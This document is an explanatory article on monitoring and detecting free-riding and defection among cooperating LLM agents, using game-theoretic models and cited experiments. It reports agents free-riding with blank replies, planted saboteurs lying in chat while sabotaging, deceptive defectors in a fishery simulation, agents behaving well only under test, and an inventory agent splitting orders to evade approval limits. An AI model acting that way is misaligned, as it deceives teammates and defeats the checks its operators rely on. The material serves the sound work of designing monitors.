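# Monitoring and Cheater Detection Among AI Agents With Partly Divergent Objectives

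## What defection, free-riding and monitoring mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that observes its surroundings and acts towards a goal with little human supervision. Companies and researchers increasingly assign several agents to one task. The result depends on all of them, but any one may gain by doing less than its share. Monitoring means using resources to gather information about what individual agents did. Cheater detection is the part of monitoring that identifies agents that benefited from joint work without doing their share.

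*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript in which two agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. A planning agent was supposed to break the problem up and supervise, and a reasoning agent was supposed to do the calculation. Instead, the planner did the calculation itself. It noticed that L occurs twice but missed that E does too, and got 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent then returned a blank, the planner declared the task finished, and the reasoning agent submitted 2,520. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260, and a partner that had counted the letters for itself would probably have caught the mistake.

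Nothing in that run crashed, and the answer arrived in the expected format. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs in its experiments also often finished without a hard error signal. Language models acting as judges disagreed about the cause of a failure even when given the same inputs.

Defection means taking an action that benefits oneself at the expense of the group's result. Free-riding means sharing in what the group produces while contributing little or nothing to it. The two often coincide, but an agent that works hard and lies about its costs to get a larger budget defects without free-riding. The monitor is the agent, program or person that checks on the agents, and the designer is whoever sets the system's rules, rewards and checks. A sanction is a penalty or withheld reward that follows a finding of defection.

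The phrase "cheater detection" is older than AI agents. In his 1971 paper on reciprocal altruism, Robert Trivers argued that animals which trade favours need a way to spot partners that accept help and do not return it. Leda Cosmides applied the idea to psychology in 1989, with experiments in which people solved a logic puzzle far more often when it involved catching someone who had taken a benefit without giving what was required in return.

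### Defection, inability and honest error

A monitor cannot tell from a missing contribution alone why an agent failed to contribute. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes the AI Village, a spring 2025 experiment in which four agents, each with its own computer and all sharing a chat room, raised just under $2,000 for charity in 30 days. One of them, GPT-4o, which Tekofsky calls the team's slacker, kept pausing itself on successive days. Its operators could not find out why, and they replaced it on the twelfth day.

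The activity record, however, looks far more like that of an agent that could not do the work than one that preferred not to. According to AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, a profile page with a machine-written summary that warns of possible inaccuracies, the agent took 1,966 computer actions in 18 active hours, spent days stuck on a PIN entry screen, and repeatedly opened a drawing program when it meant to check email. The record does not explain why the agent paused.

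An agent that fails to do its part may be defecting, unable to do the work, or making an honest mistake. A deliberate defector is able to do the work, but whether it does depends on what it gains by not doing it. An unable agent would fail under any incentive. An agent that makes an honest error can do the work and was doing it, but got it wrong this time. A single blank turn or wrong number fits all three explanations, so a designer has to change the conditions and observe the agent again. If the agent improves when its work becomes visible or the stakes rise, that points to defection. If it improves on an easier version of the task, that points to a lack of ability. Honest errors mostly go away when the agent repeats the task. None of these tests is conclusive, since a deliberate defector that recognises a test can behave well until it ends.

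The remedy depends on why an agent failed to do its part. A sanction can deter deliberate defection, but an agent that cannot find the email program needs a different job.

The reasoning agent in the ELLIPSE case fits none of the three well. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly each agent's turn affected the next one. Both agents had influence before training, but after they were trained on a shared reward, the reasoning agent's influence had shrunk and nearly all the influence was the planner's. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the pair scored 75.0 per cent untrained, 74.4 per cent trained, and 75.6 per cent trained with a prompt that forbade empty replies. Those gaps are only three to six problems, so the fall in influence is better evidence than the scores. The agent had at least some ability that it was not using. It was free-riding, but without a motive, because both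 agents received the same reward and ran on the same model weights, so it had nothing to gain at the planner's expense.

An agent that contributes little may be doing so deliberately or may lack the ability to do more. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) judged that most of the risk to organisations came from insufficient capability rather than strategic deception, but advised readers to keep watching for deception as models improved. They were writing in July 2025, and the models they discussed have since had several successors. Greater competence has not made it easier to tell whether low contribution is deliberate. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) recounts that when the AI Village repeated its fundraiser, GPT-5.4 no longer fell asleep but searched the Village's history over and over. Tekofsky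 likens this to refreshing a mailbox so that nobody hands out new tasks. The searches alone do not establish that GPT-5.4 was avoiding work, but they do show that the number of actions an agent takes is a poor measure of its work.

### Two games

Game theory models what an agent would gain by defecting. In the simplest case, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, and each receives one of four payoffs: T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, or S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A standard choice is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

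| Payoff to the first agent | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| First agent defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Suppose two coding agents review each other's work, and each can cooperate by reading it carefully or defect by approving it unread. An agent that defects gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each agent therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent has a reason to defect even though all do better if all cooperate. Other orderings of the four payoffs give other games, such as the stag hunt and snowdrift, in which an agent's best choice depends on what the other does.

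For larger groups the usual model is the public goods game. Each of N agents starts with an endowment e and puts some amount c_i of it into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor α, and everyone receives an equal share whatever they put in. Agent i earns

e − c_i + α(Σc)/N, with 1 < α < N,

where Σc is the sum of all contributions. Two lines show why contributing nothing pays:

- One more token from agent i changes its own payoff by −1 + α/N, which is negative because α < N.
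- The same token changes the group's total payoff by −1 + α, which is positive because α > 1.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran this game with seven copies of a language model, an endowment of 20 tokens and α = 1.6. With all seven in one pot, every token that an agent contributes brings it back about 0.23. If everyone gives everything, each earns 32. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. A single free-rider among six full contributors earns 47.4, and the other six get 27.4 each. (The experiment added a second stage with sanctions, in which an agent could spend one token to take three from another.)

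The models did not all free-ride, although the payoffs gave them an incentive to. The experimenters counted a contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding. By that measure, Llama-3.3-70B never free-rode and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini free-rode 69 per cent of the time. Both models are now old and the figures are of historical interest, but they show that the equilibrium of a game may not predict what a particular model will do. The payoffs show when an agent has an incentive to free-ride, but finding out whether it does requires testing.

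### Repeated play and what the agents can see

Agents that meet again can make cooperation pay. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, explain this with a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. Its force depends on the discount factor δ, which is how much the next round counts relative to the present one or, equivalently, the probability that there is a next round. Against a grim-trigger partner,

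- cooperating for ever earns R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ);
- defecting now earns T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2, so the agents need at least an even chance of meeting again after each round. This no longer holds if both know which round is the last. A defection in the last round can't be punished, so both defect there. That removes the threat of punishment from the round before, so both defect in that round too, and so on back to the first.

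Conitzer and Oesterheld are wary of relying heavily on repeated interaction to sustain cooperation, because some interactions happen only once. Repeated games also have many equilibria, good and bad, and the agents must settle on the same one. In a model they cite of players on a social network, the largest group able to sustain cooperation went directly from all players to none as the parameters changed gradually.

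With AI agents, the designer controls much of this. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks cannot carry out grim trigger, and an operator who swaps models every few weeks lowers the chance that the same two agents will meet again. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the agents saw everyone's past contributions, but under labels that changed every round. An agent could therefore punish a free-rider immediately but could not recognise it in the next round.

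The threshold of one half also assumes perfect monitoring, where every agent sees exactly what every other agent did. Under imperfect monitoring, agents see only a signal that depends on the action and can be wrong or incomplete. In the seven-agent public goods game, a contributor that sees only its own payoff of 27.4 can work out that 20 tokens are missing from the pot, but not whether one agent kept back all 20 or six agents kept back a little over three each.

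A monitor's quality can be described by its detection rate q, the probability that it flags a defection, and its false-alarm rate f, the probability that it flags a cooperative action as a defection. Perfect monitoring means q = 1 and f = 0. An unforgiving strategy works badly even when monitoring is slightly imperfect. Suppose two agents always intend to cooperate, the monitor wrongly flags each action with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and either agent responds to a flag with grim trigger. The chance of no false alarm in 20 rounds (40 actions) is 0.95⁴⁰, about 13 per cent.

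Detection also depends on what the monitor looks at, because an agent's actions may not match its messages. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, put four agents into a version of the cooking game Overcooked and gave one of them hidden instructions to misbehave about 30 per cent of the time while remaining cooperative in the chat. One kind of saboteur promised to handle the pot and went elsewhere. Another took over its teammates' jobs. A third left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, which slowed everyone who came after it. The team eventually named the saboteur in at least 88 per cent of episodes of each kind, but it noticed the third kind roughly 30 steps later than the others because no single move revealed the sabotage. Since the saboteurs were instructed to misbehave, these figures show how visible misbehaviour is, not how often agents misbehave unprompted.

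In the same experiment, vigilance harmed teams that had no saboteur. Their performance fell by 37.5 per cent when Heo and colleagues told the honest agents to identify whoever was causing a breakdown.

### How objectives come to diverge in part

Agents working on a common task are seldom pure teammates or pure rivals. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding et al., 2026) models the payoff of an agent between these extremes as a weighted sum of a private payoff and a team payoff, where the shared weight, w, is the weight on the team payoff. Several factors can push w below 1.

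The plainest reason for agents' objectives to diverge is that the agents work for different principals, meaning different people or organisations. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give. Both value climate work at 2 units per dollar, whoever pays for it, and each values clean streets in its own town at 3 units per dollar. If both give to the climate, each fund gets 40,000 units of value. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other pays for climate work, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. The funds therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even though they agree about most things.

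The problem also arises when all the agents have a single owner. Reid and colleagues list mixed motives as one of six main failure modes of systems in which one organisation configures and deploys every agent. They describe a personnel agent that processes new hires and depends on an IT agent for accounts and a finance agent for payroll. If the company scores the IT agent on how quickly it closes requests, that agent does well by closing them half done, and the unfinished work hurts someone else's results. Rewarding the group can cause problems too. One risk studied by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* is that agents leave their assigned roles because shared rewards are combined with penalties for idling.

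The same effect occurs when careful work uses up one agent's time, computing budget and tool calls but benefits the whole group. Huang and colleagues also study agents that avoid demanding tasks and pick easy ones when capacity is short. In their simulations of this general type, warnings and appeals to fairness often failed to prevent such behavior when nothing in the environment enforced them.

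Even a slight private advantage from doing less can be enough to undermine cooperation. In another example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, and the service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is that overall quality plus a bonus, which can be read as effort saved. The agent that chose the lower quality gets a bonus of 4, or each gets 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each earns 9. An agent that drops to 6 earns 10, but the other then does best by dropping to 5, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and earn 2. The result also holds on longer quality scales, where the same bonus can be an arbitrarily small part of the payoff.

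Training can also produce the behaviour when nobody has given the agents different goals. The method that Zhang and colleagues examined scores a whole conversation by its final answer, applies that score to every turn, and divides by the number of turns so that long conversations do not dominate. Among conversations that end in the right answer, each turn of a shorter one therefore usually gets more reinforcement. In the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies were shorter, so training favoured them when they reached the right answer. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it, so the division can be only part of the cause.

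## Working out whether the agents have a reason to defect

A designer who knows how the system scores each agent can work out before deployment whether that agent gains by defecting, and so what monitoring has to achieve.

The first step is to list each agent's options as simply as the task allows, such as doing the work or skipping it, or reporting the true cost or padding it. The next step is to estimate T, R, P and S from the agent's own score or instructions, not from what the company would like. If T is greater than R, an agent gains by defecting on a partner that cooperates. If P is greater than S, it gains by defecting on a partner that defects. Provided that mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection, these two comparisons identify the game.

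| Game | Payoffs | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Cooperate | Defect |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | Defect | Cooperate |
| No dilemma | R > T and S > P | Cooperate | Cooperate |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the snowdrift game, also called chicken, snow blocks the road for two drivers. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

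One task can produce any of the three. Suppose two coding agents depend on a broken test suite. A working suite is worth b to each of them, and repairing it takes c in time and tokens, which they split if both help. Then T = b, R = b − c/2, S = b − c and P = 0.

- If b = 4 and c = 2, then T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 0, which is a snowdrift game.
- If the repair costs 6 instead, then T = 4, R = 1, S = −2 and P = 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma.
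- If the repair costs 2 but neither agent can finish it alone, a lone worker wastes its effort. Then R = 3, T = P = 0 and S = −2, which is a stag hunt.

An instruction such as "keep the tests working" fits all of these. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same ambiguity in *GT-HarmBench* when they used a language model to match entries in a catalogue of AI risks to six two-player games. The 604 entries that involved strategic interaction fitted three games each on average. To specify a single game, they had to write a payoff for every outcome into each scenario, after which 1,530 of 1,535 scenarios had the intended payoff ordering.

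The payoffs in an agent's instructions can also differ from those in the software. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes a simulation of agents drawing on a common stock in which no free-riders appeared. Free-riding was impossible because the software granted every request in full, restocked the store even from zero, and left the stock level out of every agent's payoff. The agents followed the scenario in their prompts rather than the payoffs in the code. A designer should therefore fill in the payoff table twice, once from the prompt and once by running the scoring code on all four combinations of actions. If the two tables disagree, an agent may follow the prompt at first, but further training on the score is likely to shift its behaviour towards the payoffs in the code.

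As in the public goods game, models do not always do what the payoffs favour. In the scenarios that Cobben and colleagues wrote, pairs of identical models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 47 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas, 57 per cent of stag hunts and 77 per cent of games of chicken. Scores differed much more between models than between games, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 98 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast at 2 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. Newer models have replaced most of the fifteen in the study, but the effect of removing the stories is a good reason to test agents with the prompts they will actually use.

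### What monitoring does in each game

In a prisoner's dilemma, monitoring deters defection only if a finding of defection leads to a sanction. When the repair costs 6, an agent gains 3 by leaving it to a partner that is working, and 2 by staying idle alongside an idle partner. A record of who skipped the work doesn't change either gain by itself. If there are no false alarms, the sanction multiplied by the detection rate has to exceed 3 to remove the incentive to defect.

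In a stag hunt, an agent gains nothing by defecting on a cooperator. It holds back because it doubts its partner. Suppose that neither agent can repair the suite alone and that the repair costs 4, so that R = 2, T = P = 0 and S = −4. An agent that thinks its partner will help with probability p expects 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4 from helping, and nothing from staying out. It should help only if p is above 2/3. The general threshold is

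p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

In a symmetric game like this one, game theorists call a choice risk-dominant if it has the higher expected payoff against a partner that is equally likely to make either choice. Here staying out is risk-dominant, although both agents would earn more if both helped. If the repair cost only 2, the threshold would be 0.4 and helping would be risk-dominant.

Monitoring in a stag hunt therefore assures each agent that the others are doing their part. An agent that thinks its partner is only 50% likely to help will stay out of the repair, which would take 4 units of its resources. If a monitor that is right 90% of the time then reports that the partner has started work, the agent's confidence rises to 0.9 and helping becomes worthwhile. The agents don't need to punish anyone, and once they all expect each other to cooperate, cooperation largely sustains itself.

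Doubt about whether others will cooperate does more damage in larger groups. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to run teams of agents on a collective reward, and tested it at intervals in a stag hunt that needed six of eight agents to choose stag. The share choosing stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. In their written reasoning, the agents cited uncertainty about the others and the four tokens that hare guaranteed, rather than self-interest. After a round in which only four agents chose stag, one agent noted that it would need at least five others. If each of its seven partners independently chose stag with probability 0.5, the chance of at least five doing so would be 29/128, or about 23 per cent. At 0.8 each, it would be 85 per cent. Written reasoning may not reveal the cause of a choice, but here it fits the arithmetic. A reliable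 public count of commitments would probably help more than a penalty for choosing hare.

In a snowdrift game, one agent has to bear a cost, and monitoring helps settle whose turn it is. One example is the repair that costs 2 and that either agent can do alone. If the agents cannot coordinate, each does the repair with probability 2/3 in the symmetric equilibrium. Both then skip it one time in nine, and each earns 2.67 on average. If they take turns, the repair always happens and each averages 3. The monitor keeps the record of turns, and an agent defects by skipping its own.

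The assurance that works in a stag hunt can backfire here, because an agent that expects its partner to do the job has a reason not to do it itself. Cobben and colleagues added either messages between the players or binding contracts to their scenarios. In chicken, models often pressed ahead when they learned that the other side would give way. Crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts.

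Assigning turns is not enough unless somebody checks that the agents take them. Zarov and colleagues ran a harsher variant of the snowdrift game in which a stranded crew had too little breathing gas and drew lots to decide who would leave and almost certainly die, but nothing enforced the result. In two runs at the end of training, the agents who were drawn left the decision to the group, the group left it to them, and the gas ran out.

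If cooperating is each agent's best choice whatever the others do, monitoring isn't needed to deter defection or to reassure agents that others will cooperate. A missing contribution then points to inability or error, so the monitor should check the quality of the work instead of looking for cheaters.

### An inventory agent and a cash-flow agent

Reid and colleagues describe an invented retailer with two agents. The inventory agent scores higher when products are available as customers order them, and the cash-flow agent scores higher when less money is tied up in unsold goods. One product occasionally sells out, so the inventory agent orders enough to keep three months' stock. The cash-flow agent delays the orders. The inventory agent then marks all its orders "critical", and the cash-flow agent responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000. The inventory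 agent gets around this by splitting large orders into purchases of $9,999. The firm loses its bulk discounts and swings between shortages and excess stock.

The inventory agent cooperates when it orders what sales justify, and the cash-flow agent cooperates when it releases such orders promptly. If the cash-flow agent cooperates, over-ordering improves availability with no downside for the inventory agent. If the cash-flow agent delays, forcing orders through protects availability. The inventory agent therefore does better by defecting in both cases. The cash-flow agent also does better by defecting, because delaying orders frees cash whatever the inventory agent does.

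This is a prisoner's dilemma only if R, each agent's score when both show restraint, is higher than P, its score when both defect. If it is, the prospect of retaliation might sustain a truce. But Reid and colleagues say that both agents technically meet their targets while the firm's profitability suffers. In that case P is about as good as R for the agents, and they have no common interest in a truce. Catching the inventory agent splitting orders would probably just lead it to another workaround, so the firm should first include the lost discounts and surplus stock in the agents' scores.

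Reid and colleagues propose simulating several months of purchasing to see whether such a conflict develops, and logging:

- each agent's own measure (stock availability for one, the time that cash stays tied up for the other) beside the firm's profitability;
- how many orders the system fills without running out, and how quickly ordering returns to normal after a supply disruption;
- a language model's classification of each change to an order as collaborative, adversarial or policy-gaming;
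- weekly availability and working capital, plotted against the best combinations the firm could achieve.

The warning sign is a rise in split orders and "critical" flags while both agents' own measures stay steady, so a dashboard with only those measures would not show it. The approval limit is also easy to evade because it applies to each order separately. Applying the limit to a week's total orders for the same product would make splitting pointless.

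### What an undetected defector costs

How much monitoring is justified depends partly on how much damage an undetected defector does. A common test bed is GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and others published in 2024. Several language-model agents share a renewable resource such as a fishery. In each round, they discuss how much to take and then choose their catches. The remaining stock grows back, but the fishery collapses if the agents take too much.

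In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) ran GovSim with groups of four agents for up to 12 rounds, and prompted one agent in each group to be uncooperative. They tried six kinds of uncooperative behaviour: greed, deception, threats, punishment, grabbing resources first and panic buying. The table gives averages over all six. Overuse is the share of catches that exceeded the sustainable level.

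| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Overuse | Rounds survived, one defector | Overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 0% | 6.0 | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 0% | 5.2 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 8% | 3.5 | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 34% | 2.0 | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 24% | 4.6 | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 43% | 1.0 | 80% |

In the study by Kulshreshtha and colleagues, cooperative groups were perfectly stable only with the two GPT models, although the summary reports this stability without that qualification. The Mistral 7B fishery collapsed after one round with or without a defector. A designer therefore has to subtract the losses caused by the group's own incompetence before attributing the rest to a defector.

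With GPT-5-mini, one defector cut the average catch from 120 units per agent to 55, a loss of about 260 units for the group. If a designer expects such a defector in one run out of twenty, the expected loss is 13 units per run. Monitoring is therefore worth at most about 13 units per run, even if it prevents the entire loss.

Groups with a greedy agent collapsed almost at once, while groups with a deceptive agent lasted longer. Kulshreshtha and colleagues attribute this to the deceptive agent's subtlety, but it may also have lasted longer because the deceptive agent took less. The greedy agent's prompt told it to take as much as possible and empty the resource as quickly as it could, and a deceptive agent that took that much would give itself away. The experiment does not separate the effect of lying from the effect of taking less. The slower collapse does not make a monitor's job easier,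 because the stock falls less conspicuously and the agent's messages are reassuring. Comparing each agent's promises with its catch would be a better check than watching the stock alone.

Like the saboteurs in the Overcooked experiment, these defectors were planted, so they cannot show how often agents would misbehave unprompted or what would cause them to. In a sample plan, the greedy agent takes 25 units a round. At that rate, it would need five rounds to pass the 120 units a cooperator collected over the whole game, and the greedy groups did not last that long. An agent trying to increase its own total would have had a reason to take less, but this one was following a script.

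Better scripts also did more damage. A simple script reduced a composite score of the group's health to 51 per cent of its cooperative level. The full method, which selected scripts partly for being persuasive and hard to detect and revised them after every round, reduced it to 16 per cent. The experiment is best read as a stress test.

### Depletion without a planted defector

A designer has to run agents without a script to find out how often they defect. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying any failure rate found in simulation by a safety factor, using a larger factor when the simulation is less like the real deployment. They also warn that rewording a prompt in effect creates a different agent, so an earlier estimate may no longer apply.

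In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran four copies of one model as households that generate and store electricity and can draw on a shared reserve. The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply going. It mentioned that heavy use could reduce future capacity but did not ask the agents to preserve the reserve. The agents could not communicate. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve in each of 24 rounds. When the reserve could replace at least that much per round, they kept it healthy. When it could replace at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs.

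This was avoidable, since the agents could have cut some of their demand or contributed more of their daytime surplus. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely self-interested households would do. With a discount factor of 0.95, these households preserved the reserve, but with 0.90 they drained it much as the models had. Whether an agent has a reason to overdraw the same reserve can therefore depend on how much weight it gives to later rounds. For long-running work, a designer should estimate T, R, P and S over the whole job instead of a single round.

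The resemblance does not prove that the models were impatient, because poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve regrows would look the same. More reasoning effort greatly reduced depletion for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but did not help GPT-5.4 mini or Grok 4.3.

Looking for an agent that behaves differently from the others may reveal nothing in such a system, since all four have the same model, role and instructions. The shared reserve is more informative. Between rounds 5 and 7 in the scarcest condition, its average level fell below the point of fastest regrowth, but it typically didn't run empty until between rounds 14 and 20. A monitor tracking total withdrawals would have had several rounds to act.

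Agents may fail to act even when they can see the problem and have the power to fix it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which five agents could write penalties into law and expel members. The agents drafted laws that would have saved the group, then voted them down. In the harshest setting, fishing alone could not support all five, so a collapse would not be evidence that anyone had cheated.

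### Larger groups

The incentive to defect usually grows with group size. In a public goods game where contributions are doubled and then shared equally, a contributor gets back half of what it puts in if the group has 4 members, but only about 3 per cent if it has 64.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 4 to 256 agents. The researchers had three models write strategies as computer programs, asking for some with a group-first attitude and others with an agent-first attitude. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users earning more. The results below are scored from 0, the worst possible total payoff, to 100, the best.

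| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 57 | 23 |
| Common resource | 91 | 15 |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games. Small groups did better in the public goods and common resource games, probably because some happened to contain only cooperators and earned enough for others to copy them. The experiment shows how selfish behaviour spreads but doesn't show how it begins, because the selfish strategies came from selfish instructions.

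The collective risk game is closer to a snowdrift game. Everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes, and any contribution beyond that is wasted. Groups did best when about half their members had cooperative instructions, and groups made up entirely of cooperators contributed too much. A monitor that pushed every agent to contribute would increase this waste, but one that assigned contributions to half the group would avoid it. The agents in the experiment had no such monitor. They could not communicate, and they saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones.

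## How far a shared objective removes the need for monitoring

A designer who sets the agents' rewards can try to remove the incentive to defect instead of watching for defection. The simplest way is to score every agent on the whole group's result. How much monitoring this saves depends on whether the agents share the entire objective, including the effort and resources the work takes, or only part of it.

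### The case for a shared objective

If every agent receives the same payoff in every outcome, an action that hurts the group hurts the agent that takes it just as much. No agent has a reason to defect, so the designer doesn't need to threaten sanctions.

Economists call a group whose members have identical payoffs a team. In their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*, Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied teams whose members have different information. The designer of such a team has to decide what each member should observe, what it should tell the others, and how it should act on what it knows.

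Suppose two agents with a shared objective repair bugs. A repaired bug adds 4 points to the team's score and each repair subtracts 2, so the team gains nothing if both agents repair the same bug. Each agent is free half the time, independently of the other. If neither knows whether the other is free, the team can average at most 1 point per bug, for example by having one agent make repairs whenever it is free while the other makes none. If each knows whether the other is free, they can have exactly one agent make the repair whenever at least one is free. This happens three-quarters of the time, so the team averages 1.5 points. A status report is therefore worth up to 0.5 points per bug. Because the agents share an objective, neither gains by lying in the report, so nobody needs to audit it.

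This argument seems especially strong for agents that are copies of one another. *AGIs as collectives* points out that anyone who trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system with broadly human-level abilities) will have strong incentives to run many copies of it, so copying may well be common. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered copies of emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the behaviour of a human brain. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same loyalties. Testers could examine those loyalties in staged situations and by inspecting the software, then run as many copies as they liked. Each copy would agree in advance to be deleted after a short time, before its values could drift, and a fresh copy would replace it.

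Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He argues that such a group could solve collective action problems without laws to enforce cooperation. For instance, if a superorganism developed a more productive kind of emulation, its members could limit how much they copied themselves to avoid driving down their own wages.

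Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applies a similar argument to companies. Coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved, which helps stop companies from growing indefinitely. If all the workers were AGIs that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, Dai expects that almost all the internal costs caused by differences in values would disappear, including monitoring and auditing. In the comments, Dai adds that copies with the same values could ask each other for information and get honest answers, whereas a buyer has a reason not to tell a monopolist how much it would be willing to pay.

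### What copies would still have to check

Shulman's scheme still involves a lot of monitoring. It replaces checks on each action with tests of each saved version, which could take much less effort. If testing a version takes 10,000 units of effort and its copies then do a million tasks, that is 0.01 units per task. But if the testers miss a flaw, every copy has it.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about emulations, replied to Shulman that when parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and that finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Frequent resets would prevent drift but would erase what each copy had learned. A single version that is good at the average task may be much worse than a specialist at each particular task. Hanson also thought that property rights, contracts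 and trade could secure most of the gains with fewer resources.

Designers of language-model agents face a mild form of this trade-off. A new instance of a model is easy to start and has no history, but a memory, specialised instructions and its own tools make it more useful. They also make it less like the other instances, so testing one gives less evidence about the rest.

Even copies whose values never diverged could coordinate badly. The researcher Rohin Shah, replying to Dai, pointed out that copies may hold different information and that sharing it takes time and effort. When he worked in large companies, his difficulty was understanding a huge, complicated plan rather than disagreeing with it. Shah later became more convinced that conflicts of interest were the larger problem. But he and Dai agreed that Dai's argument does not seem to apply to a collection of AI services that are each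 optimised for a different task. The retailer's inventory and cash-flow agents are more like such a collection than like a set of identical copies.

### How much sharing is enough

An agent that shares the objective only in part values an outcome at (1 − w) times its own payoff plus w times the group's average payoff, where w is its shared weight. In the public goods game, one more token from an agent changes its own payoff by −1 + α/N and the average payoff by (α − 1)/N. Contributing is therefore worthwhile when

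(1 − w)(−1 + α/N) + w(α − 1)/N > 0,

which simplifies to

w > w* = (N − α)/(N − 1).

With seven agents and α = 1.6, the threshold w* is 5.4/6, or 0.9, so an agent that puts 85 per cent of its weight on the group's average payoff still does best by contributing nothing. The threshold rises with group size. When α is 2, w* is 0.67 for a group of 4 and 0.98 for a group of 64.

Because the payoffs are linear, an agent just below the threshold should contribute nothing and an agent just above it should contribute everything. A small error in the designer's estimate of w can therefore lead the designer to predict full contribution when the agent will contribute nothing, or the reverse. The incentive to contribute is also weak above the threshold. In the seven-agent game, an agent with w = 1 gains only 0.086 units of value from each token it contributes. If contributing a token also carried a private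 loss of 0.1 units that the designer had not counted, the agent would do better by keeping its tokens.

The threshold looks much lower if w applies to the group's total payoff instead of its average. The condition is then

w > (N − α)/[α(N − 1)],

which is about 0.56 for the same seven agents. The agents have not become any more cooperative. The total is seven times the average, so a weight of 0.56 on the total expresses the same preference as a weight of 0.9 on the average. A statement that agents put "60 per cent of their weight on the team" therefore means little unless it also specifies how the team's payoff is calculated.

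### How sharing changes the game

Partial sharing can also turn one game into another, and so change what the monitor has to do. In a two-player game, mutual cooperation and mutual defection give both agents the same payoff, so w does not affect R or P. T and S move towards their average as w increases. The table shows this for two prisoner's dilemmas, both with R = 3 and P = 1.

| Shared weight | Starting from T = 5, S = 0 | Starting from T = 4, S = −2 |
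|---|---|---|
| 0 | T = 5, S = 0: prisoner's dilemma | T = 4, S = −2: prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | T = 3.75, S = 1.25: snowdrift | T = 2.5, S = −0.5: stag hunt |
| 0.9 | T = 2.75, S = 2.25: no dilemma | T = 1.3, S = 0.7: stag hunt |
| 1 | T = 2.5, S = 2.5: no dilemma | T = 1, S = 1: borderline |

The temptation to exploit a cooperator (T − R) disappears when w exceeds 2(T − R)/(T − S), and the fear of cooperating alone (P − S) disappears when w exceeds 2(P − S)/(T − S).

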